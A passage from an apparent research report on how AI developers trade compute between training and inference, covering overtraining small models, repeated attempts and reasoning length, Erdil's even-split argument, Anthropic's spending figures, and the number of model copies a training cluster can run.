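A small model's storage capacity also limits what it can gain from more text. In *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.3*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models on invented biographies and found that they stored at most about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when it appeared 100 times. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 1 billion parameters can hold about 250 megabytes of facts, and one the size of Llama 3 8B can hold about 2 gigabytes. Llama 3 8B was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 59 terabytes of text.

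On these figures, longer training helps a small model learn facts up to a point. A fact that appears 100 times in 1 trillion tokens appears about 1,000 times in 10 trillion, and the amount of factual information the model stores roughly doubles. The model then reaches its capacity, and the developer has to add parameters or let the model look facts up. Skills that apply to many texts, such as grammar or simple arithmetic, use less capacity relative to what they contribute, so a small overtrained model can do well at them and still store much less factual information than a larger model with a similar loss.

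Banaxi, in *Extreme Overtraining in Tiny Language Models*, trained a model with 0.9 million parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. Its combined score on several tests peaked at 4.55 after 20 billion tokens, about 22,000 per parameter, and had dropped to 3.31 by 180 billion. If the model had only run out of room to store what it learned, its score would have leveled off instead. A version trained at the Chinchilla rule's 20 tokens per parameter did no better than chance, so the rule gives far too little text for a model this small.

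This is a single model with low scores throughout, and limited capacity alone does not explain the decline, since under the loss law more text never raises the loss. Its ratio of tokens to parameters is also hard to compare with other models' because its vocabulary had only 384 tokens, each representing much less text than one of Llama 3's 128,000. Still, Qwen3-0.6B was trained on about 60,000 tokens per parameter, well beyond the point where Banaxi's scores peaked. Alibaba would probably have noticed the same decline in a model that size, but it has not published what the model would have scored with less text.

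### Which limits bind now

The supply of text is already the tightest limit on training large models for longer. At Qwen3-8B's ratio of 4,400 training tokens per parameter, a model with 70 billion parameters would need about 310 trillion tokens, more than eight times what Alibaba used. A small model can store only a fixed amount of factual knowledge however long it is trained, and this is one of the main drawbacks of choosing one.

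Fine-tuning damaged OLMo-1B, a released model trained on roughly 3,000 tokens per parameter, a ratio that developers now use. The 7-billion-parameter models that showed no decline were trained on at most about 430 tokens per parameter, less than a quarter of Llama 3 8B's ratio, so they are weak evidence that current models of that size would avoid the damage. SmolLM3, at about 3,700, shows that the risk exists at 3 billion parameters but depends on the learning rate, so a developer can reduce it without shortening the training run.

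The evidence on quantization is similar. Released models trained on thousands of tokens per parameter become more sensitive to quantization, mostly when the learning rate falls. Training on more text can make the quantized model worse overall, but Kumar and colleagues observed this only in models with well under a billion parameters, and for models the size of Llama 3 8B it is still an extrapolation. The evidence that longer training lowers scores without any fine-tuning or quantization is the weakest, because it comes from a single model with fewer than a million parameters.

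## How reasoning and repeated attempts change the best model size

Overtraining moves compute from use to training. A developer can also do the reverse by training a model with less compute and letting it do more work on each task. Researchers call this extra work test-time compute. The model can write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, or it can attempt the task many times and a person or program can pick the best attempt. The number of tokens per task is then no longer fixed, and the best model size depends on how much the extra tokens improve the results.

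### The trades as they looked in 2023

Villalobos and Atkinson made the first broad survey of these tradeoffs. They estimated how far each of several techniques can shift compute between training and a single inference without changing performance, leaving out any further shift where the exchange rate was worse than six to one. Their figures are in orders of magnitude, so 1 means a factor of ten and 2 means a factor of a hundred.

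| Technique | Range in training compute | Range in inference compute | Effect of larger scale | Compute that models of 2023 kept low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing the ratio of text to parameters | 1.2 | 0.7 | none | training |
| Tree search in games | 1.6 | 1.6 | range vanishes near perfect play | mixed |
| Pruning (removing the least important weights and retraining) | about 1 | about 1 | range grows slightly | training |
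| Repeated attempts, cheap checking | 3 | 6 | range grows | inference |
| Repeated attempts, expensive checking | 1 | 1.45 | none | inference |
| Chain of thought (written reasoning) | no estimate | no estimate | unknown | inference |

By far the largest tradeoff is between training and repeated attempts, where a million times more inference compute replaces a thousand times more training compute. This requires a task where a computer can easily check answers and wrong attempts do no harm. Villalobos and Atkinson's examples are writing programs that must pass automatic tests and formally proving mathematical statements. They expected few economically important tasks to qualify, but named hacking and chip design as possible ones.

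Two measures of success show why checking matters. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k independent attempts is correct, so more attempts can only raise it. N@k counts only n of the k attempts, chosen by a filter. When DeepMind's AlphaCode could submit only ten programs per problem in programming contests, its success rate levelled off because the filter did not always keep the best ones. Under that limit, 28 times more inference compute replaces only ten times more training compute.

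Villalobos and Atkinson had little confidence in the million-fold figure. They had extended their curve over twice the range of the data behind it, and on an easier set of mathematics problems even pass@k levelled off.

They also expected companies to keep widely deployed models near the low-inference end of these ranges, since inference is the main cost at scale. Only the company itself or a few customers would then use more capable versions that require more inference compute.

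### Hex

The cleanest measurement of such a trade comes from Hex, a board game in which two players take turns placing pieces and each tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 neural networks to play it. The networks learned by playing against themselves using AlphaZero, a method that combines a network with a tree search through possible continuations. The search covered 64 positions per move during training, and Jones varied this between 1 and 512 in later matches.

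On a 9 × 9 board, each tenfold increase in training compute reduced the compute needed per move by a factor of about 15 at equal playing strength, until the search had shrunk to a single position. Jones had expected test-time compute to be far less valuable than training compute, and suggests that each can replace the other so smoothly because search at test time has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve play across all the positions that might arise.

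Training compute and inference compute per move still differ greatly in absolute terms. One of Jones's networks that could learn perfect play takes about 500,000 FLOP to evaluate a position, so a search of 64 positions takes 32 million per move. Cutting that by a factor of 15 saves 30 million FLOP. If this requires raising training compute from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁷ FLOP, the player must make three billion moves to save as much compute as the extra training used.

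Jones also found that a Hex player with twice its opponent's compute wins about two thirds of the time. The same odds hold in a toy game where each player draws random numbers in proportion to its compute and the highest number wins. Playing Hex may therefore amount to sampling strategies and keeping the best, though Jones notes that the matching odds could be a coincidence.

Villalobos and Atkinson extended these experiments and found that the trade-off between training and search depends on the level of play. Among weak players, cutting training tenfold required about 40 times more search. Near perfect play, cutting search 13-fold required 40 times more training, and at perfect play the two could no longer be traded for each other.

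### What reasoning models changed

Both studies predate reasoning models. Villalobos and Atkinson could not quantify chain of thought, because in 2023 users could only choose whether to ask for it. From late 2024, with OpenAI's o1, DeepSeek-R1 and their successors, developers could train how long a model reasons, using reinforcement learning on its own attempts. Customers can often adjust that length too.

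*OckBench* (Du, Kang and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of such an adjustment on 200 questions in mathematics, programming and science. At its medium setting, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 answered 86% correctly with an average of 4,692 tokens. At the highest setting, it answered 90% correctly with 13,271 tokens, and the cost of the whole test rose from $28 to $80. Companies now sell the high-inference version to ordinary customers, which Villalobos and Atkinson had not expected.

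*The Reasoning Tax* (2026), an analysis of 151 test runs on seven benchmarks, found that reasoning tokens help more on problems that need a sequence of inferences than on recall of facts or tests that models have nearly mastered. This limits what a small model can gain, since reasoning cannot supply a fact that the model never stored.

### A small model against one 14 times larger

Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, examined whether a small model with extra test-time compute can beat a larger one. They tested a version of Google's PaLM 2 on 500 high-school maths competition problems. In one method, a second model, the verifier, scored the steps of many attempted solutions and steered the search towards the promising ones. In the other, they fine-tuned the model to revise its own answers repeatedly. They sorted the problems into five levels of difficulty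 for this model and chose the best method for each level, which took as little as a quarter of the compute needed to generate complete solutions and pick the highest-scoring one.

They then compared the small model with one that had about 14 times as many parameters, was trained on the same amount of text and gave one answer per question. For a small model with N parameters, D training tokens and T tokens served at one answer per question, the total compute of the two is equal when

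14 × (6ND + 2NT) = 6ND + m × 2NT,

where m is the factor by which the small model can increase its inference compute. This gives

m = 14 + 39 × D/T.

With 0.16 tokens served for every training token, the small model can use 258 times its ordinary compute on each question. That multiple falls to 63 at 0.79 tokens served per training token and to 16 at 22, because the saving in training compute happens only once and is divided among more questions as demand grows.

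At low demand, the small model generally won on easy and medium questions and sometimes on harder ones. On hard questions or at high demand, the larger model was usually the better use of compute. No search method helped much on the hardest fifth of the problems. High demand favours a smaller model trained for longer if each question gets one answer, as in the calculation by Sardana and colleagues. But if the smaller model needs many attempts to match the larger one, high demand multiplies the compute those attempts use.

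The comparison favoured the small model in some ways. The larger model had no verifier and no second try. Sorting the problems by difficulty took 2,048 attempts on each one, which Snell and colleagues did not count in the compute used. The verifier was imperfect. On easy problems, stronger search lowered accuracy because it found solutions that the verifier scored highly for the wrong reasons, some only one or two steps long. During revision, the model turned about 38% of its correct answers into wrong ones, so a verifier or a vote had to choose among the versions.

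*Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reports that a model with 1 billion parameters beat one with 405 billion on the MATH-500 benchmark when the smaller model used the search method that worked best for it. It also reports that the best method depends heavily on the model, the verifier and the difficulty of the problem. In *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*, Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025) compared eight open models with 7 to 235 billion parameters and also found that no method was always best.

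### Many weak attempts or one strong one

Snell and colleagues worked with existing models, while Roberts and colleagues asked which model a developer should train if the model will attempt each question many times.

Suppose a large model solves 50% of questions in one attempt, while a model a tenth of its size solves 10%. For the same compute, the small model gets ten attempts. If its chance is the same on every question, then

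pass@10 = 1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65%,

and it beats the large model. A success rate of 6.7% per attempt would be enough to draw level.

Real questions differ in difficulty. If the small model solves half of them 20% of the time and the other half never, its average is still 10%, but its pass@10 drops to 45% because repeated attempts don't help on questions it can't solve, and the large model does better. A forecast of pass@k must therefore account for how the chances vary across questions as well as their average.

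Roberts and colleagues set two separate limits, one on training compute and one on the inference compute for each token of the answer:

6ND ≤ C_train and 2Nk ≤ C_inf.

A model with N parameters can make k = C_inf/2N attempts within the second limit. They predict the result in two ways. The simpler way adds a term to the Chinchilla loss law:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + G/k^γ

Here L measures success on a task. It is the average negative logarithm of the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. With k = 1, the new term is a constant and the formula has the same form as the original law. When both budgets are fixed, a larger N means both less training text and fewer attempts, so the best size satisfies

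αA/N^α = βB/D^β + γG/k^γ.

The condition for a compute-optimal model does not include the last term. This term makes the right side larger, so N must be smaller to restore the balance.

The other way predicts pass@k directly. It assumes that a model's chances on the various questions follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, a and b. The average chance is a/(a+b), and a larger sum a+b means that the questions are more alike in difficulty. Roberts and colleagues estimate both parameters from the loss that the Chinchilla law predicts for the task. The result is

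pass@k = 1 − b/(a+b) × (b+1)/(a+b+1) × … × (b+k−1)/(a+b+k−1).

Each fraction is the chance that the next attempt fails, given that all the earlier ones did. The fractions grow because a question is more likely to be hard if every earlier attempt at it failed. With a = 0.5 and b = 4.5, the first attempt fails 90% of the time, and the tenth fails 96% of the time if the first nine failed. Pass@10 is then 45%, compared with 65% if every question had the same 90% failure rate.

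### What the experiments found

Roberts and colleagues fitted both formulas to 106 models with 5 million to 901 million parameters, trained on roughly 50 million to 120 billion tokens. They took 85 from earlier work and trained the other 21 at high ratios of tokens to parameters. They tested all 106 models on four public benchmarks and four sets of 1,000 simple questions that other language models had written.

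Both formulas put the best model far below the compute-optimal size, and the one based on the Beta distribution put it lower than the loss formula did. When Roberts and colleagues fitted the formulas to only the 85 existing models and predicted the results of the overtrained ones, the average errors were 2.8% for the loss formula and 8.4% for the Beta formula. Both sets of predictions were somewhat too optimistic.

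The direct comparison used 2.56 × 10¹⁹ FLOP of training compute and 2 × 10⁹ FLOP of inference compute per token. That much inference compute is enough for 27 attempts by a model with 37 million parameters, about two by a model with 455 million, or one by the largest model.

| Task | Best overtrained model | Pass@k | Chinchilla-optimal model | Pass@k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 37 million | 49.9% | 455 million | 27.3% |
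| OpenBookQA (science) | 37 million | 1.40% | 901 million | 0.30% |
| SciQ (science) | 37 million | 1.20% | 611 million | 0.22% |
| ARC-Easy (science) | 149 million | 0.14% | 611 million | 0.07% |
| Simple knowledge | 84 million | 14.6% | 901 million | 5.8% |
| Simple arithmetic reasoning | 37 million | 57.9% | 901 million | 18.4% |
| Cause and effect | 37 million | 8.1% | 901 million | 1.4% |
| Spatial reasoning | 37 million | 6.0% | 901 million | 1.1% |

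The small, overtrained model scored higher on all eight tasks. LAMBADA is the clearest comparison. By the 6ND rule, the 455-million-parameter model had about 21 training tokens per parameter, while the small model had about 3,100. If all the passages were equally hard, the small model would need to guess the word in 2.5% of its attempts to reach its score of 49.9%, while the larger model's score implies 13.5%. The larger model can therefore be several times more accurate per attempt and still score lower overall.

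The same training budget allows only about 5 tokens per parameter for the 901-million-parameter models. On five of the eight tasks, the overtrained model was therefore compared with one trained on far less text than the 20-token rule recommends, even though Roberts and colleagues identified this less-trained model as the optimum for the task.

Overtrained models kept their advantage after fine-tuning, but it became smaller on some tests. Roberts and colleagues fine-tuned the models on each of the three science benchmarks. When they trained only on the answers, the best overtrained model scored 66.8% on SciQ and the Chinchilla-optimal model scored 57.6%, a much narrower relative lead than before fine-tuning. On ARC-Easy the scores were 8.2% and 3.4%. The best ratio of tokens to parameters fell somewhat but remained well above the Chinchilla recommendation. This agrees with the finding by Springer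 and colleagues that overtrained models are harder to fine-tune.

### How far the result carries

None of the models had more than a billion parameters. The forecasts extend to 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute, almost 400,000 times the largest budget in the experiments.

The low scores also favour small models. When the chance of success p is tiny, pass@k is close to k × p, so 27 attempts are nearly 27 times as likely to succeed as one. A small model then does better unless p rises at least as fast as the number of parameters. The benefit of extra attempts shrinks much sooner on tasks that models solve half the time. The scores may be low partly because of the scoring method. Roberts and colleagues calculated the probability that a model would produce the reference answer, so a correct answer in different words got no credit.

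This test differs from practical use mainly in leaving out the work of checking answers. Pass@k counts a question as solved if any attempt is right, and the compute budget includes nothing for finding out which one. That is nearly realistic for programs with automatic tests, but on LAMBADA, only someone who already knows the missing word can pick it out of 27 guesses.

*InfoOrgBench* (2026), a test in which AI agents organise scattered information, shows how much the gain from repeated attempts can depend on being able to pick the best one, even for a current model. Using the reference answers to pick the best of three runs by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra raised the average score by 4.5 points. Combining the runs without the reference answers changed it by −0.2 points with one method and +0.5 with another, and used three times as many tokens as a single run. Without a good way to check answers,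 a developer who trains a small model for repeated attempts may get results little better than a single attempt would give.

The calculation also covers only independent attempts, not a single long chain in which each step builds on the last. It takes the training and inference budgets as given, so it does not determine how to divide spending between them. Ege Erdil has proposed a roughly equal split.

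### Larger models that reason more briefly

When a model reasons at length, the number of tokens it generates depends partly on the model itself. If a larger model reaches the answer in fewer tokens, a smaller model loses part of its advantage. Du and colleagues compared two models in Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family. The 9-billion-parameter model had an accuracy of 21.5%, while the 397-billion-parameter model, which has 17 billion active parameters, reached 67.5%. The larger model's answers were about 26,000 tokens long, and the smaller model's were 4.4 times as long. By the 2N rule, the larger model used less than half as much compute per question, although its weights need far more memory.

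That gap is probably wider than in ordinary use, because Du and colleagues chose questions on which models write very different numbers of tokens. Other tests found smaller savings. In *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter model scored about 93% with 4,000 tokens, and a 1.5-billion-parameter model about 84.5% with 5,200. The larger model wrote 23% fewer tokens but used 3.6 times as much compute. *Can LLMs Solve ASP Problems?* (2025), which tests models on a form of logic programming, found that larger models in a family scored higher, but their chains of reasoning were almost as long as those of the smaller models.

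Answer length also depends on more than model size. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which compares 25 models, found that models of similar accuracy can differ sharply in the number of tokens they use, and that more accurate models do not always use fewer. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 answered the OckBench questions with about a quarter of the tokens that Opus 4.6 used, at nearly the same accuracy. Longer answers do not always cost more. DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote 26 times as many tokens as OpenAI's GPT-5.4 for about the same accuracy, but its output for the whole test cost $4.70, compared with $9.50 for GPT-5.4, because its price per token was much lower.

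Counting memory makes a stronger case for larger models. Sadhukhan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Kinetics*, point out that the 2N rule leaves out most of the cost of long reasoning. For an answer of L tokens to a short prompt, they put the cost at about

2NL + (r + I)κL².

Here κ measures the data that attention stores for each token, r depends on how many attention heads share that data, and I converts the time spent reading memory into an equivalent amount of compute. The first part is the usual compute for the parameters, which doubles when the answer gets twice as long. The second is the compute for attention, which quadruples. Above about 4,000 tokens, they estimate that attention takes 10 to 1,000 times as much compute as the parameters.

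A smaller model saves little on attention. Qwen3-32B has more than 50 times as many parameters as Qwen3-0.6B, but stores only 2.3 times as much data for a text of 32,000 tokens. Counting only the parameters, a 14-billion-parameter model writing 8,000 tokens uses about the same resources as a 4-billion-parameter model writing 24,000. When attention is included, the smaller model can write only about 9,000 tokens with the same resources as the larger one.

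Sadhukhan and colleagues tested Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. Up to about 14 billion parameters, switching to a larger model was a better use of compute than letting a smaller one reason for longer. It was also better than giving the smaller model more attempts, even though the researchers counted a problem as solved if any attempt was right. For another family of models, distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the threshold was about 7 billion. Too little training is unlikely to explain the weakness of the small Qwen3 models, since Alibaba trained the smallest on about 60,000 tokens per parameter.

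The models Roberts and colleagues tested are all far below these thresholds, and their answers were too short for attention to matter much. The two results therefore apply to different kinds of work. A small overtrained model suits short answers that a computer can check, while a model of moderate size looks better for long reasoning, at least in a data centre with many users. Sadhukhan and colleagues caution that a smaller model may still be preferable on a home computer, where reading the weights can take most of the time.

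Response time can also favour the larger model. *Rethinking Model Efficiency* (2026) reports that, on tasks with images, small models reasoning at length took longer and did worse than larger models giving short answers.

These effects change the rule for choosing a model's size when demand is high. Let C be the training cost, S the lifetime cost of serving, and e the percentage by which S falls when the model gets 1% smaller at the same loss. The condition for the lowest total cost becomes

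αA/N^α = (βB/D^β)(1 + eS/C).

If a smaller model writes as many tokens as a larger one and each takes 2N operations, e is 1 and the formula reduces to the one derived earlier for single answers. If nearly all of the work is attention, e is about 0.24, because the stored data grows by only 18% when a Qwen3 model doubles in size. If the smaller model also needs more tokens, e is lower still. With the difference in output length between the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter models above, e falls slightly below zero, so demand is no reason to overtrain. This estimate is rough because those two models differed in quality as well as size.

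Sparse attention can restore the advantage of small models. The model reads only selected parts of the stored data for each new token, so the resources needed for attention grow in proportion to the length of the answer instead of its square. Sadhukhan and colleagues found that this made models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters competitive again over a wider range of budgets. Their main comparison assumed an ideal choice of what to read, but a practical version that selects whole blocks of tokens matched the accuracy of ordinary attention with up to 8.6 times fewer resources.

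## How total compute divides between training and serving

Longer reasoning and repeated attempts increase the number of tokens a model processes for each task, so its lifetime inference compute equals its training compute sooner. The two are equal after 3D inference tokens, where D is the number of training tokens, so a model trained on 15 trillion tokens reaches that point at 45 trillion.

Large providers now process that many tokens very quickly. Google's *I/O 2026* (2026) reports that the company's products processed 9.7 trillion tokens in May 2024, about 480 trillion in May 2025 and over 3.2 quadrillion in May 2026. Processing 45 trillion tokens took more than four months at the 2024 rate and takes about ten hours at the 2026 rate. Part of this traffic comes through Google's APIs, which let other companies' software send requests to its models and handled about 19 billion tokens a minute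 in May 2026. AdExchanger's *Google Earned More Than $100 Billion In Ad Revenue Last Quarter* reports that the API figure had reached 32 billion a minute, or 46 trillion a day, by the third-quarter earnings call.

Google's *Alphabet investor presentation* (2026) describes tokens as the units of data that the company's models process, so the totals include both what the models read and what they write. The Decoder, in *Google boasts 1.3 quadrillion tokens each month*, objected in October 2025 that such figures mostly reflect computing effort, not real usage. A model that reasons for thousands of tokens before a short reply raises the count without serving anyone new. But the break-even calculation depends on computing effort, not the number of users. The harder problem is that Google's total pools different models, so nobody outside the company can compare it with one training run. A model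 trained on 15 trillion tokens that handled 1% of the May 2026 traffic would break even in about six weeks.

### Erdil's argument for an even split

In early 2024 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company was generating about 100 billion tokens a day, or some 36 trillion a year. Models at the time were trained on around 10 trillion tokens, which takes as much compute as generating 30 trillion. A year of serving therefore used about as much compute as one training run. Later that year, Ege Erdil argued in Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* that this similarity was not a coincidence.

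Suppose a company uses 1 zettaFLOP (10²¹ FLOP) for training and 100 for serving. Overtraining and the other techniques described earlier let it exchange one kind of compute for the other, at a rate Erdil takes to be roughly one to one in orders of magnitude. The company can then train with ten times as much compute and serve with a tenth as much, and its users will notice no difference. Its total falls from 101 zettaFLOP to 20. A company that starts with 100 for training and 1 for serving can save just as much by making the opposite trade, but once the two amounts are equal, neither trade reduces the total.

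The exchange rate need not be one to one. Say that b orders of magnitude more training compute save a orders of magnitude of inference compute. A company that uses C for training and S for serving can then move to any point

C × 10^(bt) and S × 10^(−at)

without changing what users get, where t measures how far it moves. If C and S already give the lowest total, a small move in either direction must leave the sum unchanged, so its derivative at t = 0 is zero:

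bC − aS = 0.

The sum curves upwards in t, so this point is a minimum, and training's share of the total is therefore a/(a+b). Erdil's example has a = 2, b = 1 and 300 zettaFLOP to divide. A company that splits them evenly can raise training compute by a tenth of an order of magnitude, lower serving compute by two tenths, and get the same performance with a total of about 283 zettaFLOP. If it starts with 200 for training and 100 for serving, the same change raises the total to 315.

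For training or serving to use ten times as much compute as the other, a/b would have to be above 10 or below 0.1. The ranges in Villalobos and Atkinson's survey are far from either threshold. Under them, training's share of total compute is 37% for overtraining and 67% for repeated attempts whose results take little compute to check.

These shares are based on averages over long ranges, but the rule requires only the rate at the point where the company operates. For overtraining, that rate can be calculated from the Chinchilla loss law. At the demand level where a half-size model is best, serving takes 62 to 78% as much compute as training, depending on which of the two fits is used. Where a quarter-size model is best, serving takes 2.2 to 3.7 times as much compute as training. Demand is 17 to 33 times as high in the second case, but the ratio of serving to training compute rises only about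 fourfold, because a developer who expects more demand also trains for longer.

The argument can fail mainly because each further saving in inference compute takes far more training as the model approaches the smallest size that can still match the larger one. Erdil describes a world in which companies have pushed every known technique for reducing inference compute to its limit, and inference still uses most of the compute. New techniques could again extend the range over which more training can reduce inference compute.

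He also leaves out that memory limits slow serving more than training, that a company pays for serving later, when chips are cheaper, and that it has to guess demand when it trains. A difference in price between training and serving compute is easier to include, because the derivation works equally well in dollars. If a FLOP costs more in serving, as Sardana and colleagues assumed, an even split of the money buys fewer FLOP for serving than for training.

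The same rule follows from maximizing the useful work that a fixed stock of chips can do. Epoch AI models output as proportional to S × C^c, where c is a/b. Running twice as many copies doubles the output, and better training makes each copy more productive. With C + S fixed, output is highest when training gets c/(1+c) of the compute, which is again a/(a+b). In this model, doubling both training and serving compute multiplies output by 2^(1+c), or by four if c is 1. Even within the range where the trade holds, that is an upper estimate for revenue growth, since more output would push prices down.

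### What companies spend

The best recent evidence on how a large developer divides its compute is Anthropic's 2026 S-1, the document an American company must publish before selling shares to the public. It gives Anthropic's total spending on compute and the cost of serving customers. The table is based on Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, and its two lower rows are the outlet's own estimates.

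| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All compute and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
| Serving paying customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion |
| Free use, at most | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion |

In early 2025, training, research and internal use cost Anthropic about as much as serving, if free use counts as serving. A year later, they cost about twice as much. A shortage of compute explains some of the change. Anthropic says in the filing that customers wanted more than its compute could supply, so it would probably have served more with more chips. Each dollar spent on serving also brought in far more revenue, because revenue grew fourteenfold while the cost of serving customers grew 2.3-fold.

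When a company's spending grows quickly, development takes a larger share of it at any moment. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's compute bill at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026 alone, up from $433 million for all of 2023. Suppose a company spends as much on serving each model as on developing it, and the serving comes half a year later on average. If its spending grows fourfold a year, the model it is developing costs twice as much as the one it is serving, so two thirds of its money goes to development at any moment. Anthropic's 2026 figures match that share, so they are compatible with Erdil's even split over each model's life. They support it only weakly, because the company was also growing fast in early 2025, when the split looked quite different.

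Companies spend most of their model development budgets on work other than final training runs. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that these runs made up 9.6% of the about $5 billion OpenAI spent in 2024. The share was 12.3% of $216 million at Z.ai and 22.6% of $141 million at MiniMax, two Chinese companies that published accounts when they listed their shares in January 2026. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and models that were never released.

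The estimates are rough. Denain and Wu converted each released model's FLOP to dollars using assumed chip prices and utilisation. About 40% of MiniMax's total comes from a single video model whose training compute is very uncertain, and excluding that model family lowers the company's share to about 12%. Chips are also idle more often during experiments than during a final run, so the final run's share of the FLOP is probably higher than its share of the money.

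If Anthropic's share lies in the same range, its final training runs in the first half of 2026 cost between $0.6 billion and $1.3 billion, while serving paid and free users cost $3.0 billion. Serving would then cost two to five times as much as the final training runs, but half as much as training, research and internal use together. Which comparison is relevant to Erdil's argument depends on what the research achieves. An experiment that finds a more efficient design improves the model without raising the cost of using it, just as extra training does, so it belongs on the training side. But the finding also benefits later models, so charging the whole experiment to the current model would overstate what that model cost.

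### Inference inside training

Training and serving compute are distinguished by purpose. This doesn't match the distinction between the arithmetic of updating a model and that of running it, because developers also run models a great deal during training.

Reinforcement learning is the main case in which training includes inference. The model generates many attempts at a task, called rollouts, and a program or another model scores them. Training then makes the model more likely to produce attempts like those that scored well. Generating each token of a rollout takes a forward pass, or 2N FLOP, as in serving, and learning from it takes the usual 6N. If the model learns once from every token it generates, inference makes up a quarter of the compute. If the developer keeps only one rollout in four, generation takes 8N for each token the model learns from, and inference makes up 57%.

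Reinforcement learning takes up a larger share of chip time than of FLOPs, because the model has to generate rollouts one token at a time. Denain and Wu assume that chips achieve 15 to 35% of their peak rate in pretraining. For reinforcement learning, they assume 5 to 20% in their main text and 1 to 10% in their appendix. If we take the geometric mean of each range, a FLOP of reinforcement learning occupies a chip for two to seven times as long as a FLOP of pretraining.

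Reinforcement learning can now take as much compute as pretraining. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) cites a report that xAI used roughly equal amounts for the two when it developed Grok 4, with about 10²⁶ FLOP for reinforcement learning. Training compute for such a model is about 12ND instead of 6ND, where D counts only pretraining tokens. Lifetime inference compute therefore equals training compute after the model has served 6D tokens instead of 3D, or 90 trillion tokens for a model pretrained on 15 trillion.

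Ord's example of how far this can go is AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's system for playing the board game Go. The network started untrained and played 25,000 games against itself in each round. Before every move, a search program ran the network thousands of times to look ahead. DeepMind then trained the network to predict the moves the search had chosen, which improved the next round's search. After 40 days and 29 million games, the system had a rating of 5,185 with search, far above the best human players, and 3,055 without it, about the level of a professional. Since the network ran thousands of times for each move it learned from, nearly all its training compute was inference.

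Ord considers whether a developer could do the same with a language model by letting it reason at length, training a new model to give the same answers immediately, and repeating. He is not sure it would work, and notes that no company is known to have done it. But the cost of trying is falling. Fernando Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a collection of benchmarks, falls by a median factor of 73 a year. A weighted average that leaves out one outlying score level gives a factor of 27.

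Companies count the inference they run internally as research in their accounts. Anthropic's figure for training, research and internal use, for example, includes rollouts and its employees' use of Claude. So a company that spends a third of its compute budget on serving may well have more than half of its chips running inference.

### How many copies a training cluster can run

When training ends, the chips that did it become free to run the model. A cluster that trains a model in t seconds performs 6ND/t FLOP a second. One copy of the model, writing v tokens a second, needs 2Nv. If the cluster can keep up the same rate of arithmetic, the number of copies it can run at once is

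(6ND/t) / 2Nv = 3D/(t × v).

For 15 trillion training tokens, 90 days of training and 10 tokens a second for each copy, that is about 580,000.

The number of copies a training cluster can run does not depend on the model's size. Each copy of a larger model needs more compute, but training that model on the same number of tokens in 90 days takes a proportionally larger cluster. Overtraining increases the number of copies. A compute-optimal model with the same training compute as Llama 3 8B would have trained on a tenth as many tokens, so after the same 90 days the cluster could run only about 60,000 copies of it.

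Real clusters run fewer, because utilisation is lower in serving. If it drops from 40% to 10%, the 580,000 copies become 145,000.

Memory also limits how many copies can run. Meta's cluster for the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 had 16,384 GPUs with 80 gigabytes each, and the formula gives about 810,000 copies at 10 tokens a second. At two bytes per parameter, the weights take up 810 gigabytes. A group of 16 GPUs can hold them with 470 gigabytes left over, enough for about 111 conversations of 8,192 tokens at 4.2 gigabytes each. The cluster has 1,024 such groups, so it could hold about 114,000 conversations. Each could run at up to 42 tokens a second, the speed at which these GPUs can read through their full memory. The cluster would run about a seventh as many copies as the formula gives, each up to about four times as fast.

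Ord quotes an estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that the chips used to train a frontier model could run "millions" of copies of it. For a 90-day training run on Qwen3's 36 trillion tokens, the formula gives 1.4 million copies. It gives twice that if reinforcement learning doubled the training compute and the cluster was large enough to finish in the same time. Lower utilisation would reduce either figure to hundreds of thousands. Amodei also expects each copy to work 10 to 100 times as fast as a person, which may require more than 10 tokens a second.

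Test-time compute reduces the number of copies that can run at once, and Ord bases much of his analysis on this. If a model's abilities depend on using 100 times as much inference compute on each task, the same chips can work on only 1% as many tasks at once, so the 580,000 copies become 5,800. A company could instead keep all 580,000 running and let each take 100 times as long, but the amount of work done in a day would be the same.

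Ord therefore expects a new model that relies on test-time compute to have a smaller immediate effect than an equally capable one that gets its abilities from pretraining. The first systems able to do some job as well as a person might cost more than the person's wages. Researchers and governments would then have time to study them before companies used them widely.

### Open weights and stolen weights

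By the same reasoning, a model's weights would be worth less if training compute stayed near the level of GPT-5 while the inference compute for each task grew a hundredfold. A company that downloaded an open model's weights, or a thief who stole a closed model's, would avoid the cost of training but still have to pay for inference, which would be most of the total cost at the scale on which people use leading models. Ord concludes that open-weight models would have somewhat less effect, both good and bad.

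He makes an exception for anyone who needs strong performance on just a few tasks, such as learning how to obtain chemical or biological weapons. Such a person can run a great deal of inference on each question, so more models would be good enough.

Overtraining has the opposite effect, because anyone who gets an overtrained model's weights for free saves more training compute and needs less hardware to run the model. Small open models trained on thousands of tokens per parameter have therefore become more useful to both honest users and thieves, while long reasoning makes the most capable systems harder for both to run.

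### Legal thresholds on training compute

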